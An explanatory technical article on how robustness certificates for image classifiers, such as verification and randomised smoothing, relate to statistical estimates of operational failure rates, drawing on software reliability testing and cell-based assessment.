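# From local robustness certificates to claims about operational failure rates

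## What does a robustness certificate prove, and what is an operational failure rate?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's output stays the same for every input in a small region around one example. Researchers developed such proofs for neural networks, mainly image classifiers, after discovering that alterations too small for a person to notice could change a network's output. An operational failure rate is the probability that a system gets a random input wrong in actual use. Certificates come from computer security and formal verification, while failure rates come from software reliability engineering. Inferring a failure rate from a certificate requires assumptions that neither field needed on its own.

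### The region around one input

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x one label from a fixed list. A neural network usually computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the label changes, although a person would see the same picture. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the decade after these inputs were discovered as a series of defences that withstood known attacks and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. Certificates are an attempt to end that cycle by proving that no alteration up to a given size changes the label.

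"Up to a given size" needs a measure of distance. A norm ball B(x, r) is the set of all inputs within distance r of x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any pixel, so a radius of 2/255 lets every pixel change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the example that an ℓ2 radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

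A certificate for x at radius r is then a proof of this:

for all x′ in B(x, r): f(x′) = f(x)

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that a certificate is sound but need not be complete. Soundness means that if the procedure issues a certificate, the predicted label is constant in the ball around the input. If the procedure issues none, the input may be vulnerable, or the procedure may have been too weak to find a proof.

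### How to get the proof

Verification methods work from the network's weights, and their basic technique is bound propagation. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, and that across the ball, a stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 (smallest a, largest b) and 1.1 (largest a, smallest b). The verifier computes bounds like these layer by layer, up to the output scores. If the lower bound on the predicted label's score is higher than the upper bound on every other label's score, no input in the ball can change the predicted label.

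The bounds can be too loose because they combine the worst cases for every neuron, even though there may be no single input that produces them all. The proof can therefore fail for an input that is safe. Branch and bound addresses this by splitting the problem into cases, such as a particular neuron being on or off, and bounding each case separately. The verifier keeps splitting until it proves every case or finds an input that changes the label.

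Exact verification can take a very long time. It is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU units, so nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable in the worst case. In practice, the best tools settle most test problems, but not all. In the annual contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. When one of the organisers ran the same tool on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable, 2,994 were still open after 1,000 seconds each. For one of the six classifiers, 14% of the questions were still open.

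Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. It replaces the network f with a new classifier g, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs f on every noisy copy and outputs the most frequent label. If p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label under noise, p₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise, then Cohen and colleagues proved that g's label is constant within the ℓ2 radius

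r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −2.33, and r = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

Votes under random noise limit what a deliberate attack can do because moving the input by a small distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. With two labels, the worst case consistent with the votes is a network whose label boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. Even then, the winning label's probability falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With the numbers above, the vote in this worst case reaches a tie at d = 1.16.

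Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a real network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the procedure would return a radius that was too large. That 0.1% is the chance of an unlucky sample during certification and does not measure how often the classifier errs in use. Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. With those settings, even a unanimous vote yields a radius of only about 3.8σ. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so an operator who deploys the underlying network without smoothing has no certificate for the deployed system.

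Some networks can be certified with less computation. If a designer builds the network so that its vector of scores moves at most L times as far as the input, then the gap between the top two scores, divided by L√2, is a certified ℓ2 radius. Computing this radius takes one ordinary run of the model. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters.

All of these are theorems about real numbers, but the programs that apply them use rounded arithmetic, and the difference can matter. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of one widely cited certifier exposed exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius inside which adversarial examples existed.

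### Certified accuracy

The standard summary figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at a chosen radius.

| Model and images | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 (Ladner and colleagues) | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Same design, trained for a larger radius | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | 57.2% | 35.5% |
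| LipNeXt, ImageNet (Hu and colleagues) | 36/255 (ℓ2) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Same design, trained for a larger radius | 1 (ℓ2) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothed classifier, ImageNet (Cohen and colleagues) | 1 (ℓ2) | 57% | 37% |

On both CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand categories, making a model certifiable considerably lowers its ordinary accuracy, and the loss grows with the certified radius. An operator who picks the model with the better certificates may well be picking the one that makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

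One minus certified accuracy also combines different kinds of shortfall. In the top row, 16.5% of the test images are misclassified. Another 17.5% are classified correctly but lack a certificate, some because an adversarial example exists and some because the verifier ran out of time. So it is not an estimate of a failure rate, though it is relevant to one.

### The operational failure rate

Reliability engineers start from the users. An operational profile, a notion that goes back to work by Musa in 1993, is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, brought it to neural networks. Write Op(x) for the profile's density at x, and let I(x) equal 1 if the model misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. The operational failure rate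 is

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

The operational failure rate λ is the total probability, in use, of all the inputs the model gets wrong. If λ is one in ten thousand and a service handles 50,000 images a day, it should expect five misclassifications a day. An output is wrong if it differs from the ground truth, which is the correct label regardless of what the model outputs. λ depends on both the model and the setting, so the same network has one failure rate in a clinic that photographs every patient under the same lamp and another on pictures from patients' phones.

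The two formulas share almost nothing except f. The certificate is a "for all" statement, and one bad input anywhere in the ball makes it false. The failure rate is a probability, so it can be tiny even when there are many bad inputs, if they rarely occur.

The certificate also concerns one input and its neighbours, whereas λ averages over all inputs that arrive in operation. Even ten thousand certificates don't establish how much of the operational profile their balls contain. Zargarbashi and colleagues offer an intermediate form of guarantee. They replace the roughly 2,000 model runs that smoothing needs for each image with a test that takes less computation, then bound the probability, over future inputs, that the test accepts an image whose label an attacker has flipped. This bound applies to a distribution of inputs, but it counts only flipped labels and so excludes images that the model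 got wrong before any attack.

A researcher chooses the norm and radius of the certified region, often because earlier papers used them. In operation, inputs change in ways the researcher doesn't choose, such as fog, a tilted camera, or a kind of object that was missing from the training set. Many such changes lie far outside any ball that current methods can certify.

The remaining difference, between an unchanged output and a correct one, matters most. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input. No alteration can change its label, so it has a valid certificate at every input and every radius. If an animal shelter used it to sort photographs, 10% of which show dogs, its failure rate would be 90%. At a kennel where 98% of the photographs show dogs, its failure rate would be 2%. The model and its certificates are the same in both places, so the certificates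 are not evidence about either failure rate.

Practical procedures certify such a classifier just as readily. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, consider one that gives the same label 75% of the time under noise, whatever the input. With two labels, the smoothing formula gives every input a radius of 0.67σ. They also point out that an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate, which then guarantees that the attacker's label is stable. Brau and colleagues, who view certification much more favourably, agree that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not whether it is correct.

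Certified accuracy counts a test image only if the model labels it correctly, so the always-"dog" model would score 10% in the shelter. But it compares the model's label with the true label only at the centre of each ball. To conclude that the model is right throughout the ball, one has to assume that the true label does not change inside it, which holds if inputs with different labels lie far enough apart (a property called r-separation).

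### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

A certificate establishes worst-case robustness, which means that no input in a small region changes the output. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random input from the same region leaves the output unchanged. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes it as the proportion of inputs in the ball that are not adversarial examples, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies the same idea to medical images.

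Suppose every input in a region around a correctly classified image has the same true label, and the model misclassifies one in a million of them. The model is then not worst-case robust in that region. A complete verifier with enough time will find a misclassified input, and it would give the same verdict if the model misclassified half the region. Probabilistic robustness is 1 − 0.000001 = 0.999999. Someone who tested 100,000 random inputs from the region would have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors, and would need to test about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. An attacker who can follow the network's gradients might find a misclassified input in seconds.

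The right measure depends on who supplies the inputs. Zhao ties worst-case robustness to security, and probabilistic robustness to reliability in settings without an adversary, where the risk must stay below some threshold but need not be zero. That seems correct, but a failure rate of "one in a million" has no meaning until someone specifies the distribution of the random inputs. Cameras seldom produce uniform pixel noise, although it is a convenient distribution to use.

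Randomised smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee, despite its name. It uses random noise to build a classifier, then proves that this classifier assigns the same label to every input within the radius.

A trained model can also be strong in one property and weaker in the other. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and seven datasets. Training on adversarial examples usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Training aimed at probabilistic robustness preserved more accuracy but gave much less protection against worst-case attacks. A team that cares only about failures in ordinary use therefore cannot assume that the most attack-resistant model is the best choice.

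Probabilistic robustness is closer to λ, but averaging it over the operational profile does not produce λ. Zhao defines such an average, "total statistical robustness", by comparing the model's output with its own output at the centre of the ball, so the always-"dog" classifier scores a perfect 1. Zhang and colleagues compare the output with the true label instead, which makes the formula measure correctness rather than stability. If the random inputs also follow the operational profile within the region, the result can be used directly to calculate the failure rate. For example, if the region with a one-in-a-million failure probability receives 2% of all inputs in use, it contributes 0.02 × 0.000001, or two failures per hundred million inputs, to λ.

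## What can testing alone establish, and what does a certificate add?

An operator can put an upper bound on the operational failure rate λ without certificates by running the model on random inputs from the operational profile, comparing each output with the ground truth and counting the errors. This bound is a baseline for judging what certificates add.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose the model passes n tests and fails none. If the tests are independent draws from the profile, a model with failure rate λ had a probability of (1 − λ)ⁿ of producing that record. The upper bound U is the rate at which the record would have had only a 5% chance:

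(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, U, is about 3/n. At that rate the tester would expect three failures, and the chance of seeing none is about 5%. At any higher rate, the chance is smaller still. Three hundred clean tests therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, and a claim of one in a million takes about three million.

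The 95% means that if many testers used this method on many models, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate is below U, because that probability depends on what one believed before testing.

Tests can easily fail to be independent. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers three million frames in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so they amount to far fewer than three million independent tests. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) warn that even small departures from independence can significantly change the conclusion.

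If the model fails k of the n tests, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. U is now the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. For a two-sided 95% interval, the upper end uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance (or zero if k is zero). With 1,000 errors in 10,000 tests, the interval runs from about 9.4% to 10.6%. When failures are rare, the one-sided bound is roughly 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. A single failure therefore raises the number of tests needed for a one-in-a-million claim from 3 million to 4.7 million.

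A developer who finds a failure will usually want to fix it and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume the fix changed nothing. Retraining a neural network can also change its output on any input, so the tests it passed before retraining are weak evidence about the new version.

### Very low rates

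Some systems need failure rates far below one in a million. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical flight-control requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. At that rate, testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

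Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. For one program, the trend reached the target only with the removal of the 23rd bug, which would have taken about 340,000 years to find. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they saw far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system directly. Certificates face the same difficulty, because any argument for a failure rate far below what testing could show depends on some assumption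 that the same amount of testing could not check.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a Bayesian analysis of an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen t₀ hours of failure-free running. The probability of at least t further hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The odds of another t₀ hours without failure are therefore even, so the observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

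These results do not set one limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts are then about the simulator and the oracle, which is whatever decides if an output was right. For an image classifier, three million reliable labels are much harder to get than three million outputs. If the labellers make one mistake in a thousand, a perfect model will appear to fail about 3,000 times, and someone has to recheck each apparent failure.

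Self-driving cars are the best-known example. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how many test miles would be needed to support various claims at 95% confidence, using US human drivers in 2013 as the benchmark.

| Claim about the cars | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
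| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles follows from the 3/n rule if each mile counts as one test. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Robotaxis have now driven about that far. In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Loupia (2026) reports 271 million driverless miles for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. At the 2013 human rate, one would expect three deaths over that distance. A record with no deaths would almost be enough to support the first claim in the table, but with one death the claim would need about 435 million miles. The calculation also treats every mile as a test of one unchanged system,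 although a fleet operator updates its software and moves into new cities.

The evidence is already strong for more frequent events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. A difference that large would be detectable within a few million miles.

### From certified accuracy to a failure rate

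A short argument can turn certified accuracy into a failure rate. Take n test inputs from the operational profile, none of which the developer used to train the model or choose the radius r. Call an input good if the model labels it correctly and the verifier certifies it at radius r. Let a be the share of good inputs in the sample, and q the probability that a random input from the profile is not good.

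Now suppose something alters each input by up to r before it reaches the model. The alteration can be random noise, a constant offset or an attack computed from the model's weights. If the true label stays the same within the ball, the model still gets every good input right, because its output was right at the centre and the certificate guarantees that the output doesn't change within the ball. Only the other inputs can cause failures, so the failure rate under alteration is at most q.

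It remains to estimate q from the sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes can stray from its expected value. The probability that q exceeds 1 − a by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

failure rate ≤ 1 − a + √(ln(1/δ)/2n), with confidence 1 − δ

If a model labels 90% of 10,000 test inputs correctly, and 60% are both correct and certified, then with δ = 0.05 the square root is 0.012. The same inequality gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 11% when applied to ordinary accuracy and about 41% when applied to certified accuracy. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives slightly tighter bounds of 10.5% and 40.8%.

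Using certificates raises the bound from 11% to 41%, and can never lower it, because every good input is also correctly labelled. The 11% bound holds only for the profile that supplied the test inputs, but the 41% bound holds for every distribution made by drawing inputs from that profile and moving each by up to r, even if an attacker designs the distribution after studying the model. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes of distribution. The radius must also be fixed in advance, since a guarantee for all radii at once takes a different argument.

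Of the 41 points, 30 come from inputs that the model labels correctly when they are unaltered but that the verifier did not certify. Running an attack helps to separate the vulnerable inputs from those that only lack a proof. If the attack changes the label on inputs that account for 20 of the 30 points, the true worst-case failure rate is roughly 30% to 40%, subject to sampling error.

More test data shrinks only the square-root term in the bound. Ladner and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result was 66.0% of images correct and certified at a radius of 2/255, so this method cannot bring that network's bound much below 34% with any number of test images. Claiming a failure rate of one in a million under alteration would require about three million fresh inputs, all of them correct and certified. Rates that low call for the exact binomial formula. If all of 10,000 inputs are correct and certified,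 Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1.2%, whereas the 3/n rule, which approximates the exact formula, gives 0.03%.

Randomised smoothing adds another term, because each of its certificates has a probability of up to α of stating too large a radius. A vulnerable input can therefore slip into the good count with probability α, and the bound becomes

failure rate ≤ 1 − a + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) + α

With Cohen and colleagues' setting of α = 0.001, the 41.2% in the example becomes 41.3%. The difference hardly matters here, but that α would rule out any claim of a failure rate below one in a thousand. Lowering α from 0.001 to one in ten million, with the same 100,000 noisy copies per image, reduces the largest certifiable radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

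The bound also describes the ideal smoothed classifier, whereas a deployed one estimates the majority vote from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which is likely for an input moved almost to the edge of its certified radius. An operator has to decide whether an abstention counts as a failure, and add a small term to the bound for the chance that the sampled vote returns the wrong label.

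### Certificates as prior evidence

Certificates might also lower the number by justifying a belief about λ before testing starts. If F is the prior distribution over possible failure rates, then after n passes and no failures the confidence that λ is at most b is

∫₀ᵇ (1 − x)ⁿ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dF(x)

A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives a probability of 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹ that the failure rate is below b after n failure-free tests. At 95% confidence, this is almost exactly the 3/n rule. Getting a lower bound from the same tests requires a prior that favours low rates, and the bound can then depend heavily on that prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand hours essentially has to believe in those odds before testing starts.

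Conservative Bayesian inference limits the effect of unjustified priors. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90% probability that λ is below 10⁻⁴, and then finds the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs can give. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the prior that gives this result as encoding the most conservative beliefs the evidence allows.

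Salako and Muhammad show how much the choice of prior can matter. Suppose an assessor wants a 99% probability that the next 46 runs will succeed. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free tests are enough. If the assessor keeps only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability (below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴), the requirement rises to 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within each range, and the assessor may have no reason to believe that spread is right.

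The most useful prior belief is a probability of perfection, p, that the system never fails on its profile at all. In the worst case, all the remaining probability sits just above the bound b, and the confidence after n clean tests is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − b)ⁿ)

With a prior of p = 0.5, 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million requires 2.9 million tests without a failure, only slightly fewer than the 3 million required by the 3/n rule. With p = 0.9, the requirement falls to about 750,000. With p = 0.95, no tests are required, because the prior alone already gives 95% confidence.

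Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that proofs and good engineering practice are evidence for perfection, not for any particular non-zero failure rate. This suits a program with a complete specification, where a proof can rule out every fault of a certain kind. It suits image classifiers badly because they make errors even on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 network with 66.0% certified accuracy, for example, misclassifies about a sixth of its unaltered test images. A single error in use disproves perfection, and if the assessor has said nothing more about the imperfect case, the worst-case probability of future success then drops to zero.

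Zhao and colleagues instead propose using robustness evidence to estimate how often a classifier fails in each part of its input space. These estimates would supply the prior knowledge that Bayesian methods need. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea. Some of the same researchers had earlier extended Kalra and Paddock's analysis to include knowledge about a car's components, but had not said where that knowledge would come from.

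To justify such a prior, an assessor would have to connect certificates to correct outputs on the operational profile. A count of certificates is not enough, because the classifier that outputs "dog" for everything has perfect certificates. The images used to set the prior must also differ from those in the later test, or the assessor counts the same evidence twice. The proofs can be wrong too, for example because of rounding errors in certification programs.

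The most direct justification would be a track record. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula gives the chance of success next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching p = 0.95 requires 18 earlier certified systems that were similar to the new one and never failed in use. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting the basic data for such a record, including how often a property that someone had "proved" turned out to be false.

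## How does dividing the input space into cells produce a failure rate?

Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into m small cells that do not overlap. Let Opᵢ be the probability that a random input in use falls into cell i, and λᵢ the cell failure rate, which is the probability that the model gets a random input from that cell wrong. The operational failure rate is then

λ = Σ (i = 1 to m) Opᵢ λᵢ

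This equation is exact, so the only difficulty is estimating both factors for every cell. Estimating a cell's failure rate also requires the correct label for inputs that nobody has labelled. Dong and colleagues, who extended the method, list seven assumptions behind the estimates, and each appears below at the step that needs it.

The running example is a game from Siemens' *AI Dependability Assessment Student's Challenge*. One player picks a region S of the unit square and a probability distribution, draws random points from the distribution and colours them red or green. The other player trains a classifier on these points and has to give an upper bound on the probability that the classifier gets the next point wrong.

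### Cells small enough to have one label

If every input in a cell has the same correct label, an assessor who knows the label of one can check the model's output on all the others. This is possible under r-separation, which means that inputs with different correct labels are at least 2r apart, so a cell less than 2r wide can't contain inputs from two classes.

The evidence for r-separation comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020). For four image datasets, the paper measures the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

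| Images | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicated picture with two different labels. Restricted ImageNet needed similar cleaning. If the duplicates were left in, the smallest distance would be zero.

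Yang and colleagues also proved that an accurate and robust classifier always exists when classes are r-separated. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An input from class y starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a shift of less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

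Dong and colleagues assume that every real classification problem has such an r, that the available data are enough to estimate it, and that all inputs in a cell smaller than r share one label. For the first three datasets in the table, r is 1.5 to 3.7 times the usual attack radius. They describe it as three to seven times that radius, which is the ratio for the distance 2r, but their calculations use the correct, halved values.

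A sample tends to overstate the separation, because adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the underlying distributions. None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lay within 0.212 of a training image from another class, so by the 3/n rule, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of new images do. This is good evidence for a claimed failure rate of 1%, but far too little for a claim of one in a million.

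The Siemens game probably breaks the assumption. If a point's colour depends on whether it lies in S, red and green points can lie arbitrarily close together on either side of the border, unless the distribution leaves a gap there. Dong and colleagues report that the border runs near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common. The smallest red-to-green distance in the data, 0.004013, then depends on the sample size.

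The cells are 0.004 wide, so there are 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them. A straight border from one side of the square to the opposite side passes through at least 250 cells, or 0.4% of the area, and no single label is right for the whole of any of these cells. The final estimate of λ is 0.49%, so errors in the border cells could be as large as the estimate. If a cell contains labelled points of both colours, the method cautiously sets its failure rate to 1, but the cell width was chosen so that this doesn't happen in the existing data.

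### Each cell's share of the profile

The obvious way to estimate Opᵢ is to count how many recorded inputs fall into each cell. With 62,500 cells, an average of 100 inputs per cell would take 6.25 million inputs. Kernel density estimation needs far fewer, because it replaces each recorded input Xⱼ with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. For n inputs in d dimensions the estimated density is

Ôp(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σ (j = 1 to n) K((x − Xⱼ)/h)

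Here K is the shape of the bump, a Gaussian in the running example, and the bandwidth h sets its width. A cell's share is the density at its centre times its volume, which is 0.000016 in the example. The inputs don't need labels, so an operator can use ordinary logs.

This step assumes that the recorded inputs follow the operational profile. Developers often break this assumption deliberately by collecting equal numbers of inputs from each class. If 1% of patients have a disease but half of the images show it, the method gives those images fifty times their proper weight. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge, or re-estimating the profile from inputs that arrive during operation.

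They chose a bandwidth of 0.2, the width of 50 cells, by cross-validation. A two-dimensional Gaussian bump with this bandwidth peaks at a density of 1/(2πh²), or about 4, so the estimated density can never exceed about four times the uniform density. Even if every recorded input lay in a single cell, the estimate would give that cell about 0.006% of the probability instead of 100%. The cells therefore capture the model's behaviour in fine detail, but they capture the profile only at a scale of about 0.2.

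This does no harm if the true density varies slowly. But if inputs are concentrated in a narrow strip where the model is weak, the estimate moves most of their probability into cells where the model may perform well, and λ is too low. Cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because it picks the bandwidth that best predicts new inputs over the whole square, most of which is irrelevant to the failures.

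The bumps also extend past the edge of the square, so with inputs spread uniformly over the square and h = 0.2, about 29% of the estimated probability lies outside it. This lowers the estimate of λ too, unless the assessor rescales the shares to add up to one.

### The label and failure rate of a cell

If a cell contains labelled data, Zhao and colleagues take the label of that data as the ground truth for the whole cell. If it contains none, they run the model on random points from the cell and take the model's most frequent output as the ground truth. This requires the model to do better than random guessing in every cell, which is the most questionable of the seven assumptions.

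Suppose there are two labels and the model gets a share p of an empty cell wrong. The vote is right if p is below one half and wrong if p is above it, so the estimated failure rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p. A cell that the model gets entirely wrong therefore has an estimated failure rate of zero. According to *ReAsDL*, the researchers' code repository, the models in the two-dimensional examples are random forests, whose output is constant over rectangular blocks. Such a model will assign a single label throughout most cells this small, and any of those cells that are empty will have an estimated failure rate of zero, whether the label is right or wrong.

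In an extreme case, a classifier always outputs "red", half of all inputs are green, and the profile is flat. If 1,000 of the 62,500 cells contain data, the method finds 500 cells where the classifier always fails and no failures in the 61,500 empty ones. It estimates λ as 500/62,500, or 0.8%, when the true value is 50%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the model performs really badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label some of the empty cells.

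An assessor can at least estimate how much depends on the votes. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, puts the probability that the next input lands in an empty cell at roughly the share of recorded inputs that are alone in their cell. If nearly every recorded image is alone in its cell, nearly all future images will land in cells whose labels came from the model.

Once the cell has a label, testing random points from it gives an estimate of λᵢ. Dong and colleagues assume that inputs are uniformly distributed within a cell. If real inputs fall in the part where the model fails more often than this assumption implies, the estimate is too low, and if they fall there less often, it is too high.

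Plain sampling works if errors are common. When they are rare, Dong and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted to neural networks. Let s(x) be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so that the model is wrong wherever s(x) ≥ 0. (Webb and colleagues treat the model's label at the centre as the right one. For a cell failure rate it has to be the ground truth.) The method approaches the errors in stages:

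1. Draw N random points from the cell and find the level L₁ that the top 10% of them reach.
2. Discard the other 90% and copy the survivors until there are N points again.
3. Move each copy by many small random steps, refusing any step that leaves the cell or takes s below L₁. The points spread out over the part of the cell where s is at least L₁.
4. Find the level that the top 10% now reach, and repeat until the level gets to zero.

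The failure rate is the product of the probabilities at each stage:

P(s ≥ 0) = Π (k = 1 to K) P(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

If five stages each keep 10% of the points and 30% of the points in the sixth are errors, the failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million. This calculation only requires estimating probabilities of 10% or more.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small collision-detection network with 500 properties that a formal verifier had already settled. The network could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172 in about 3 seconds per property, whereas plain sampling took about 3 minutes and missed the 8 with the rarest violations, even with 10¹⁰ random points. Both methods returned zero for the 328 properties that the network could not violate.

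Those settings used 10,000 points with 1,000 steps each, so one stage takes about 10 million runs of the network. Splitting gains little at an error rate of one in a million, because six stages take 60 million runs and plain sampling would produce about 60 errors in the same number of runs. At one in a trillion, splitting needs about 120 million runs, while plain sampling would need 100 trillion to produce 100 errors.

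The result is still an estimate. The moving points may never reach a separate pocket of errors, and the algorithm stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen cut-off. A zero therefore doesn't prove that there are no misclassified inputs, though a non-zero result comes with an actual example of one. Dong and colleagues also compared their method with 100,000 plain random samples on a decision tree that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients. The two estimates agreed, which supports the sampling more than the labels or the profile.

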